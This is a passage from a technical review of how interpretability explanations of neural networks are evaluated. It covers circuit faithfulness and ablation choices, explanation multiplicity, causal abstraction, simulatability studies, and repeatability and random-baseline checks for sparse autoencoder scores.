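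A faithful circuit should also make the model's mistakes, but the faithfulness ratio doesn't measure whether it does. In the example above, the model is wrong on 10% of inputs and the circuit on 14%, and faithfulness is 0.90 regardless of how their errors overlap. The two are both right or both wrong on 96% of inputs if the circuit fails wherever the model fails, and on 76% if their errors never coincide. Unrelated errors would already produce 79% agreement, so it helps to use a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa would be 0.81 with the most possible overlap and −0.13 with none.

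Measures that compare outputs input by input are therefore stricter. Méloux and colleagues use the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the model's, and other researchers compare the full probability distributions over outputs. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit they studied matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well. When Mueller and colleagues test whether a model represents a given variable, they drop every example the model gets wrong, so a high score on this test doesn't mean that the explanation predicts the model's errors.

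### What each kind of ablation lets through

All of these figures depend on what replaces the activations outside the circuit.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | everything the part carries | zero may be a value the part never takes |
| Activations from a noisy input | detail that the noise swamps | can put the model in unnatural states |
| Average over a data set | what varies between inputs | what is constant still gets through |
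| Value from another input (resampling) | what differs between the two inputs | what they share still gets through |
| Constant tuned to do least harm | what varies between inputs | the constant may itself help with the task |
| Random mixture of kept and ablated parts | a different portion on each run | a rare harmful combination may never come up |
| Worst combination a search can find | whatever is most damaging to lose | may reject an explanation over states that never occur |

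Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit looks correct, using a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a text, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges matters only because it carries the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes them and makes the edge look essential. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three search algorithms that ablate by resampling, and all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead, and had all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

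Both circuits are valid, and which one is appropriate depends on whether the task includes working out positions. The same choice comes up in indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task in this literature, where the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". If the replacement values come from similar sentences about other people, the ablation preserves the information that a name should come next. The resulting circuit explains why the model chooses Mary over John but may not explain why it produces a name at all.

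Random and worst-case ablation can reveal parts outside the circuit that matter but cancel each other out. Suppose one such part always adds 5 to the logit difference and another always subtracts 5. Setting both to zero changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. If a random draw keeps 80% of the first part's output and 30% of the second's, the first adds 4 and the second subtracts 1.5, which shifts the logit difference by 2.5. A worst-case search would keep one part whole and remove the other, which shifts the logit difference by 5. Uniform Gradient Sampling, one of the methods that Mueller and colleagues test, uses similar random mixtures to find circuits. It estimates the probability that each edge belongs to the circuit by sometimes keeping the edge, sometimes removing it and sometimes keeping a random fraction of it.

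### How much the method changes the result

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then rescored the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced the activations of whole nodes with averages, only at the word positions that the circuit left out. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Using resampled activations gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every position lowered them further. The scores also depended on how many sentences were used to compute the averages.

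Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues advise ablating edges if a circuit is defined by edges, and ablating at particular positions if it is defined at those positions. Following the advice makes this circuit look less faithful, because ablating edges at particular positions gave the median well over 100%. Other choices, such as the replacement value, depend on what the researcher wants to explain.

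*Explanation Multiplicity*, from August 2026, varied seven choices at once on the same model and task: the search objective, the ablation, the source of replacement inputs, the faithfulness metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. It ran 15,840 combinations, all using settings from published work. For each circuit, fixed code generated a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. In the most common statement (41.1%), the early layers were mainly responsible, and in the next most common (28.5%), the late layers were. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

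Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The study's rule for choosing how many edges to keep gave circuits of 10 to 10,000 edges, and 60% of them had either 10 or 10,000. The combination of ablation and replacement inputs accounted for 78.8% of the variation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the study compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%, which is still high for statements that might go into a safety file.

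How often the rule found an acceptable circuit also depended on the metric. It found none for 78% of the combinations that used sufficiency, but for only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much is lost when the circuit is removed. About half of the surviving circuits therefore came from one of the four metrics, so the 73.2% figure partly reflects the study's design. The study covers one small model and one task, and it is not yet known whether larger models would do better or worse.

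### Two scores in one benchmark

Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the parts of a model that help it perform a task, and finding all the parts that affect its performance, including those that harm it. Their benchmark gives each goal its own score. Both scores are based on a curve of the faithfulness ratio against circuit size, for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges. For the first goal, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. For the second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a public competition, keeps both scores.

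Mostly the same methods do well on both scores, but the results can differ sharply. On multiple-choice questions with the language model Llama 3.1, a method that selects nodes had the best CPR, 1.87, and a CMD of 0.33. A method that selects edges had a CPR of 1.00 and the best CMD, 0.09. The first method looks much better for finding what drives correct answers, but the second is preferable for learning how the model works, since a CPR far above 1 means that the circuit and the model behave differently.

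This comparison is between methods, though, not circuits, because the benchmark builds circuits differently for each measure. It uses the parts with the most positive effects for CPR and the parts with the largest effects in either direction for CMD. If both were measured on the same series of circuits, a CPR of 1.87 would mean a CMD of at least 0.87.

CMD can also penalize a correct finding. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method may correctly identify parts with strong negative effects and include them in its circuits, which lowers the ratio and raises CMD. Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. The area is computed over the proportion of edges, so circuits with more than a fifth of the model's edges make up 80% of it, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up just 1%. A method can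 therefore rank highly even if its small circuits, the only ones a person could hope to read, are poor. The curve itself is more useful than either score for judging compactness.

The type of ablation used to find a circuit also affects its score. One edge-selection method found IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with a CMD of 0.03 using resampling, 0.29 using averages and 0.30 using tuned constants. But the benchmark evaluates every circuit by resampling, so these differences mainly show that circuits score best when they are evaluated with the ablation used to find them.

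Similar disagreements arise for explanation methods that assign importance to parts of the input instead of parts of the model. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 such methods on models that process documents and checked whether different faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in the same order. Five metrics correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with them. Two others, Infidelity and Monotonicity, didn't correlate with the rest.

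In this setting, neither monotonicity nor infidelity distinguished good explanations from bad ones, and Saifullah and colleagues consider both unsuitable for it. Monotonicity is a pass/fail test that nearly every explanation failed, because slight noise is enough to cause a failure. Infidelity gave nearly every method almost the same score. A low correlation is therefore not evidence that these metrics measure another aspect of faithfulness. Researchers should check that each metric gives different methods clearly different scores before interpreting a low correlation.

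### When several explanations pass

Even if metrics agreed better, more than one explanation could fit the same model. In their small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues counted 85 perfect circuits, each of which could be read as logic gates in 536 ways on average. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible. When they started from the two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network.

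One objection is that XOR has only four distinct inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. Networks that had to compute several functions at once did have fewer valid explanations, at least up to four functions. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large language model, so the problem could be milder there, but the team reasonably asks for a demonstration that it is.

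Another reply is that different circuits may carry out the same mechanism, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested this by checking whether its circuits were right on the same prompts. The circuits agreed on 60% of the prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of the agreement was due to chance and the circuits were not interchangeable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that a circuit can match the same abstract description in more than one way, and compares circuits through simplified representations from which the output can still be read.

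Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. This is enough for someone who will use the model in the conditions already tested, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know what it will do elsewhere, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on a new one. Such disagreements are also the best way to make progress, since each one suggests an experiment that would rule out one of the explanations.

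Those who want a unique explanation can tighten the criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different account. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out, or in requiring it to pass several kinds of test at once.

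### When a flexible mapping can match anything

The algorithm-first approach rests on causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the proposed algorithm adds two-digit numbers and has a variable for carrying the one. This variable is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we run the algorithm on 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The researcher then runs the network on 17 + 25, replaces the activations thought to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, and checks whether the network also outputs 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

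The carry may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert back. In most studies the map is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can take any form, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task.

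The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps enough information to tell them apart, that each layer has activations that can produce every output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Roughly, a map of unlimited complexity can itself perform the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. It can recognize which input an activation came from, work out what the algorithm would output after the swap, and select an activation that leads to that output.

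Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on the IOI task for Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task and so aren't covered by the theorem. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. On another task, however, one of three proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map, including the flexible ones, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

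Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, as Sutter and colleagues agree, but it assumes that models store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the proposed variable. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations, a narrower class, failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

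*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented. To show where, the researcher has to assign each variable a separate block of the network and show that the match still holds.

A better defence is that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

 

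In another IOI experiment, accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another. The maps generalized to new sentences only when the names had appeared in training.

Philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's steps, but critics showed that almost anything would then qualify. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction but accept that it needs an account of which mappings to allow. They argue that researchers should look for one in generalization and prediction. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues already tests generalization, because its private IOI examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

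## Testing whether people or models can predict behaviour from an explanation

Simulatability tests check whether an explanation helps someone predict what a model will do next. Participants have to predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. An explanation may match the model closely and still not help them do this.

### Two kinds of prediction and a control

In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, after reading that a model refused an applicant a loan because of a low income, the participant might predict its decision for the same applicant with a longer work history. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a version in which participants choose the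 change themselves, editing an attribute of the input to try to change the model's output.

A test also needs a control condition without the explanation, because people who know the right answer can often guess the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, add three safeguards. In forward tests, they explain one set of examples and test people on another, so the explanations can't give away the answers. They pick inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them, so someone who always gives the right answer scores only 50%. They also make people answer every question, because an explanation that covers only a few inputs would look too good if people could skip the rest.

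The usual score is the gain in accuracy over the control condition or, when the model outputs a number, the average distance between people's predictions and the model's. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the normalized gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The same five-point rise from 60% gives 12.5%. Normalizing makes easy and hard tasks more comparable, but the result becomes very noisy when people are nearly always right without the explanation.

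Detecting small gains in accuracy requires large samples. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 330 independent answers in each condition. A rise from 65% to 70% requires about 1,400. Several answers from one person are not independent, which raises the number needed, but giving the same people the same questions in both conditions can lower it.

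### Experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. The students gave 2,166 answers about models for two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's outputs on those new inputs again.

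Two of the five kinds of explanation in the study had a statistically significant effect in at least one comparison. LIME, which approximates a model around one input by a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, from an average of 63%. Both estimates have a margin of error of about 9 points. They are also the best two of twenty comparisons, about one of which would be significant by chance alone. Since no group repeated the test without explanations, some of the improvement could come from seeing everything twice. The study is therefore weak evidence that any of the five kinds helped.

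The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that predictions were more accurate for explanations with higher ratings. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but had no clear effect on accuracy. People's ratings of an explanation therefore can't replace a test of whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour.

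A much larger study tested whether people who can simulate a model also use it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted inputs. The model used two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) for some participants and eight for others. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers chose models and apartments for which the rounded predictions were almost always the same, so the groups differed in little except how the model was presented. In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Each group had about 250 people,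 enough for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The model greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who had seen a formula were worse at correcting this mistake. Their own estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who had seen no formula. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

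In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes as well as those who didn't. In the fourth, the difference between the groups returned, but it essentially disappeared when participants saw a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. In the first two experiments, people without a formula may also have had an accidental advantage. They seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did, and then kept their own estimates low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference also appeared in the fourth experiment, where participants didn't have to guess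 the model's prediction.

Speed is another way to score simulation. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, timed people as they worked out the outputs of decision trees, and used the times to choose between trees that were all accurate enough. After each test, the researchers used a statistical model to choose the untested tree that people might be fastest with, and tested it next. Over ten rounds on data about mushrooms, the search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths. On census data, it moved towards trees that used few different inputs. The best proxy for people's speed therefore seemed to depend on the data set, and a researcher who had chosen one measure of compactness in advance could have picked a tree that took people longer.

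The evidence for this is limited. Seven machine learning researchers took the census tests and nine took the mushroom tests, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. In a pilot with online workers, the average times for two trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, but times varied too much from person to person to distinguish the trees. A calculation without participants gives stronger evidence that measures of compactness disagree, since the best tree by one measure can rank far down the list by another. It doesn't show which measure predicts people's speed.

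### Explanations that give away the answer

A written explanation can reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. For example, "Running too hard leaves people exhausted" makes it easy to guess that the model chose "exhaustion", whether or not the sentence describes how the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to correct for this.

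A language model acts as the simulator and predicts the output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, it counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and LAS is the average of the two gains. Here is an invented example with 100 explanations:

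| Explanations | Number | Right from input alone | Right from both | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 (40%) | −20 |
| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 88 (88%) | +20 |

The overall gain is 20 points, but LAS is (30 − 20) / 2, or 5, because the explanations mislead the simulator whenever they don't contain the answer.

The correction can reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the simulator predicted 92.3% of outputs with one model's explanations and 90.1% with people's. The LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for people's, each with a margin of error of about 4 points.

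LAS gives both groups equal weight, even when one is very small. Hase and colleagues estimate that people's explanations leak about 85% of the time on these questions and about 97% on another data set. In the second case, the remaining 3% would determine half of the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage can make the correction fail. Good explanations can also leak, since good reasons often point to only one answer.

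Three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 examples to check whether it was a fair substitute for a person. Their results on which explanations leaked correlated with the simulator's at 0.53. For the gain on individual examples, the correlation was only 0.29.

### Language models as simulators

Counterfactual questions avoid the most direct kind of leakage, because the explanation is about a different input. They also require many more predictions, so researchers now mostly use language models instead of people to make the predictions. Earlier, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced participants with algorithms trained to do the same task. It checked, partly against Hase and Bansal's results, that the algorithms did relatively well with the explanations that had helped people.

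*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines two scores for free-form explanations, precision and generality. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also say that penguins can fly. Precision is the share of such inferences that match the model's real answers, and generality measures how varied the questions are for which a reader can make such inferences. The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions. Mayne and colleagues point out that this approach has no control condition in which readers predict the answers without the explanation, so it doesn't show how much of the 80% is due to the explanations.

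Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with people as simulators, asking both to judge whether an explanation logically implied an answer to a new question. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (kappa 0.49 and 0.50). On a second task, about which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 again matched the level of agreement between people, but that level was very low, with both figures below 0.3.

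A more recent study, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), found less encouraging results. It had 28 people and a language model predict GPT-4's yes/no answers to follow-up questions. The language model made the same prediction as the people about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with 50% for coin flips. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% on 700 questions, a difference that would often arise by chance between two independent samples of that size. People's confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

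Language models appeared to benefit much more than people. Averaged over explanations from three models, the gain was about 15 points for a stronger simulator and 30 for a weaker one. Some of this gain may come from the simulators answering more questions instead of answering more accurately. On one type of question, the weaker simulator was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer. Even so, anyone who had tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much these explanations help people.

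Mayne and colleagues' own study is broader but includes no human participants. They tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of which asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. In each pair, the second question described a similar case that differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted the answers, and the explanations gave normalized gains of 11% to 37%. The highest possible gain is below 100% because models don't always give the same answer twice. For one model with a gain of 36%, Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit at 78%.

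These gains may not carry over to less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Ordinary explanations from both models in the study helped none of the five simulators. Explanations from versions trained to explain themselves helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

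### When prediction and faithfulness conflict

Mayne and colleagues treat their score as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. Even if that is right, an explanation that helps with prediction may not be faithful, as their own control shows. They replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The unrelated models had no access to the first model's workings, yet their explanations produced about nine tenths of the normalized gain (for example, 31.7% instead of 35.9% for the GPT-5 models). The small advantage of a model's own explanations, which appeared in all five model families, is better evidence than the full gain that models have some information about themselves.

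Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar for step-by-step reasoning on reading comprehension questions. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the task. For example, if the reasoning shows that the date in question isn't in the passage, any competent model is likely to say that there is no answer.

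A simple explanation can also predict well because it names something that usually accompanies the real cause. Suppose a lending model decides by postcode, and the explanation says that it rejects people with low incomes. If the two rules agree on 95% of applicants, the explanation correctly predicts 95% of the decisions. Questions that change the income but keep the postcode would show that the explanation is wrong, but such cases are rare in real data. Mayne and colleagues took their questions from real records, which avoids absurd combinations but makes it harder to separate causes that usually occur together.

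Counterfactual questions catch some false explanations. In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five simulators to predict wrongly. But even a perfect score on every possible input would not show that an explanation is faithful, because the table and the chain of gates for computing parity predict the same outputs.

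Conversely, a true account may be too long to use. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful but nobody can follow. *The Standard Interpretable Model* gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which can be well defined and still be too much for anyone to process.

Even far fewer than a thousand terms can be too many for people to use. In the first two apartment experiments, the eight-input formula described exactly and completely how the model set its prices, yet the people who saw it predicted those prices less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no formula. A language model could easily do the arithmetic, so the formula would presumably score well if a language model took the test. Testing only language models can therefore make explanations that are too long for people look highly simulatable.

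## Checking a score for noise and against random baselines

Before using one of these scores to compare networks or dictionaries, researchers need to know whether it is repeatable and what score a random baseline would get. They need to check repeatability first, because a baseline doesn't help if the score changes from run to run.

### Whether a score repeats

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation (ICC). The researcher scores the same units several times, changing something that should not matter, and splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

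ICC = variance between units / (variance between units + variance within units)

Suppose the units' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores for any one unit have a standard deviation of 0.05. The ICC is 0.0100 / (0.0100 + 0.0025), or 0.80. If the repeated scores also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.50. By a common convention, values below 0.50 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. The ICC also falls when the units are more alike, even if the noise stays the same. An estimate at or below zero means that two scores for the same unit were no more alike than scores for two different units.

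*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how repeatable autointerp scores are by rescoring SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity tests whether a latent's strongest activations occur only on text that fits its description. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

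| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text (4) | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples (5) | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model (2) | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description (4) | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

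Simulation and detection scores changed little when a description was reworded, but much more when a different ten examples were drawn from the 100 passages on which a latent fires most strongly. For one Pythia latent, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the descriptions were so similar, van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the variation came from the passages used for testing.

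The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, although the paper describes average scores as mostly stable. Independent sampling noise in about 240 latents would move the average by only about 0.02, so something that affects all latents must have changed between draws. The ICC counts such a shift as noise, which is right for comparing scores from two papers but too strict for ranking latents within one run. Even with such shifts removed, the published averages and spreads imply an ICC of only about 0.1.

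Two other results in the table need qualifying. A low ICC across bodies of text isn't always a fault, since a latent for legal terms may deserve different scores on court rulings and on computer code. But the highest-scoring latents also changed between two collections of general web text, where specialization is a poor explanation. The fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so there was hardly any signal to repeat. Fuzzing may be more dependable in a pipeline where its scores are further above chance.

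Averages over a dictionary can be steady even when the scores of individual latents vary. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that one SAE's average autointerp score varied by only about 0.004 between random seeds. A researcher can therefore sometimes compare two dictionaries with a score that is too noisy for choosing individual latents.

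### What to fix and publish

Comparisons between papers are only safe if the pipelines match. van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to publish:

- the name, size and type of the text
- the number of activating examples and how they were selected
- the number of independent draws
- the explaining model and its version
- at least one measure of repeatability

The judging model and the prompts also belong on this list, because the study used the same judge throughout and so didn't measure how much the choice of judge matters. The rule for including latents belongs on it too, because requiring ten activating examples instead of one halved the number of Apertus latents that could receive a score.

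As a minimum check, the team recommends repeating the random draw and requiring an ICC of at least 0.5. It also recommends checking that the lists of top-scoring latents from different draws overlap at least twice as much as chance predicts. The second threshold is too lenient. With 240 latents, two top-ten lists pass if they share a single latent, so passing is no use to someone who wants to study the ten best.

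Averaging over draws helps if the errors are independent. The average of k draws has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). For detection on Pythia, with an ICC of 0.18, averaging five draws gives a reliability of 0.52, and reaching 0.75 takes 14 draws. Averaging doesn't help where the ICC is zero.

### Networks with random weights

A perfectly repeatable score may still reward the wrong thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The equivalent test in interpretability is to run the full analysis on a network that has learned nothing.

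*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on three randomized versions of each model. The first version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The second kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomized the rest. The third was the network before training. As a control, the researchers also fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector each time it appeared.

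They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. On the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower, and earlier work on one-layer networks also found a clear difference. The scores therefore seem to distinguish trained models from randomized ones less well as size increases, at least within this family of models.

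A random network can produce such scores because it processes each word consistently. The same vector enters the network whenever "dog" appears, and the random layers turn it into vectors that still differ from those for "cat". An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on "dog", and the description "the word dog" predicts its activations well.

Heap and colleagues checked for this by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is zero if a latent fires on only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network, but in the randomized networks it was generally lower and didn't show the same rise. Entropy can't replace the autointerp score, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Together, though, the two measures separate the three cases, because the control has a low autointerp score and the random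 networks have low entropy.

Other scores separate trained networks from random ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for small sets of dimensions that pick out a concept. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and randomly initialized ones scored 0.60 to 0.68. Chance is 0.5, so without the randomly initialized models for comparison, a reader might have taken a score of 0.65 as modest evidence of learning.

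### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. They built three baselines and trained the remaining parts on the same data as an ordinary SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent adds a random direction that never changes.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
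- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

On one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline for each score came close to the fully trained SAE. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on autointerp, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test replaces latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others.

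No single baseline achieved all three results. The soft-frozen decoder had the best autointerp and editing scores, and the frozen decoder had the best probing score:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

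Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. An edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5 on causal editing, since it fails to move Paris to Japan but preserves everything else. The frozen decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over 0.5 on probing, but only a quarter on editing. On another Gemma layer and on a Llama model, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing, so we can't tell from those results whether training helps.

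Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Over three seeds, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. But the gaps are often small, and if researchers report a score of 0.72 without a baseline, readers can't tell that random directions can get 0.69.

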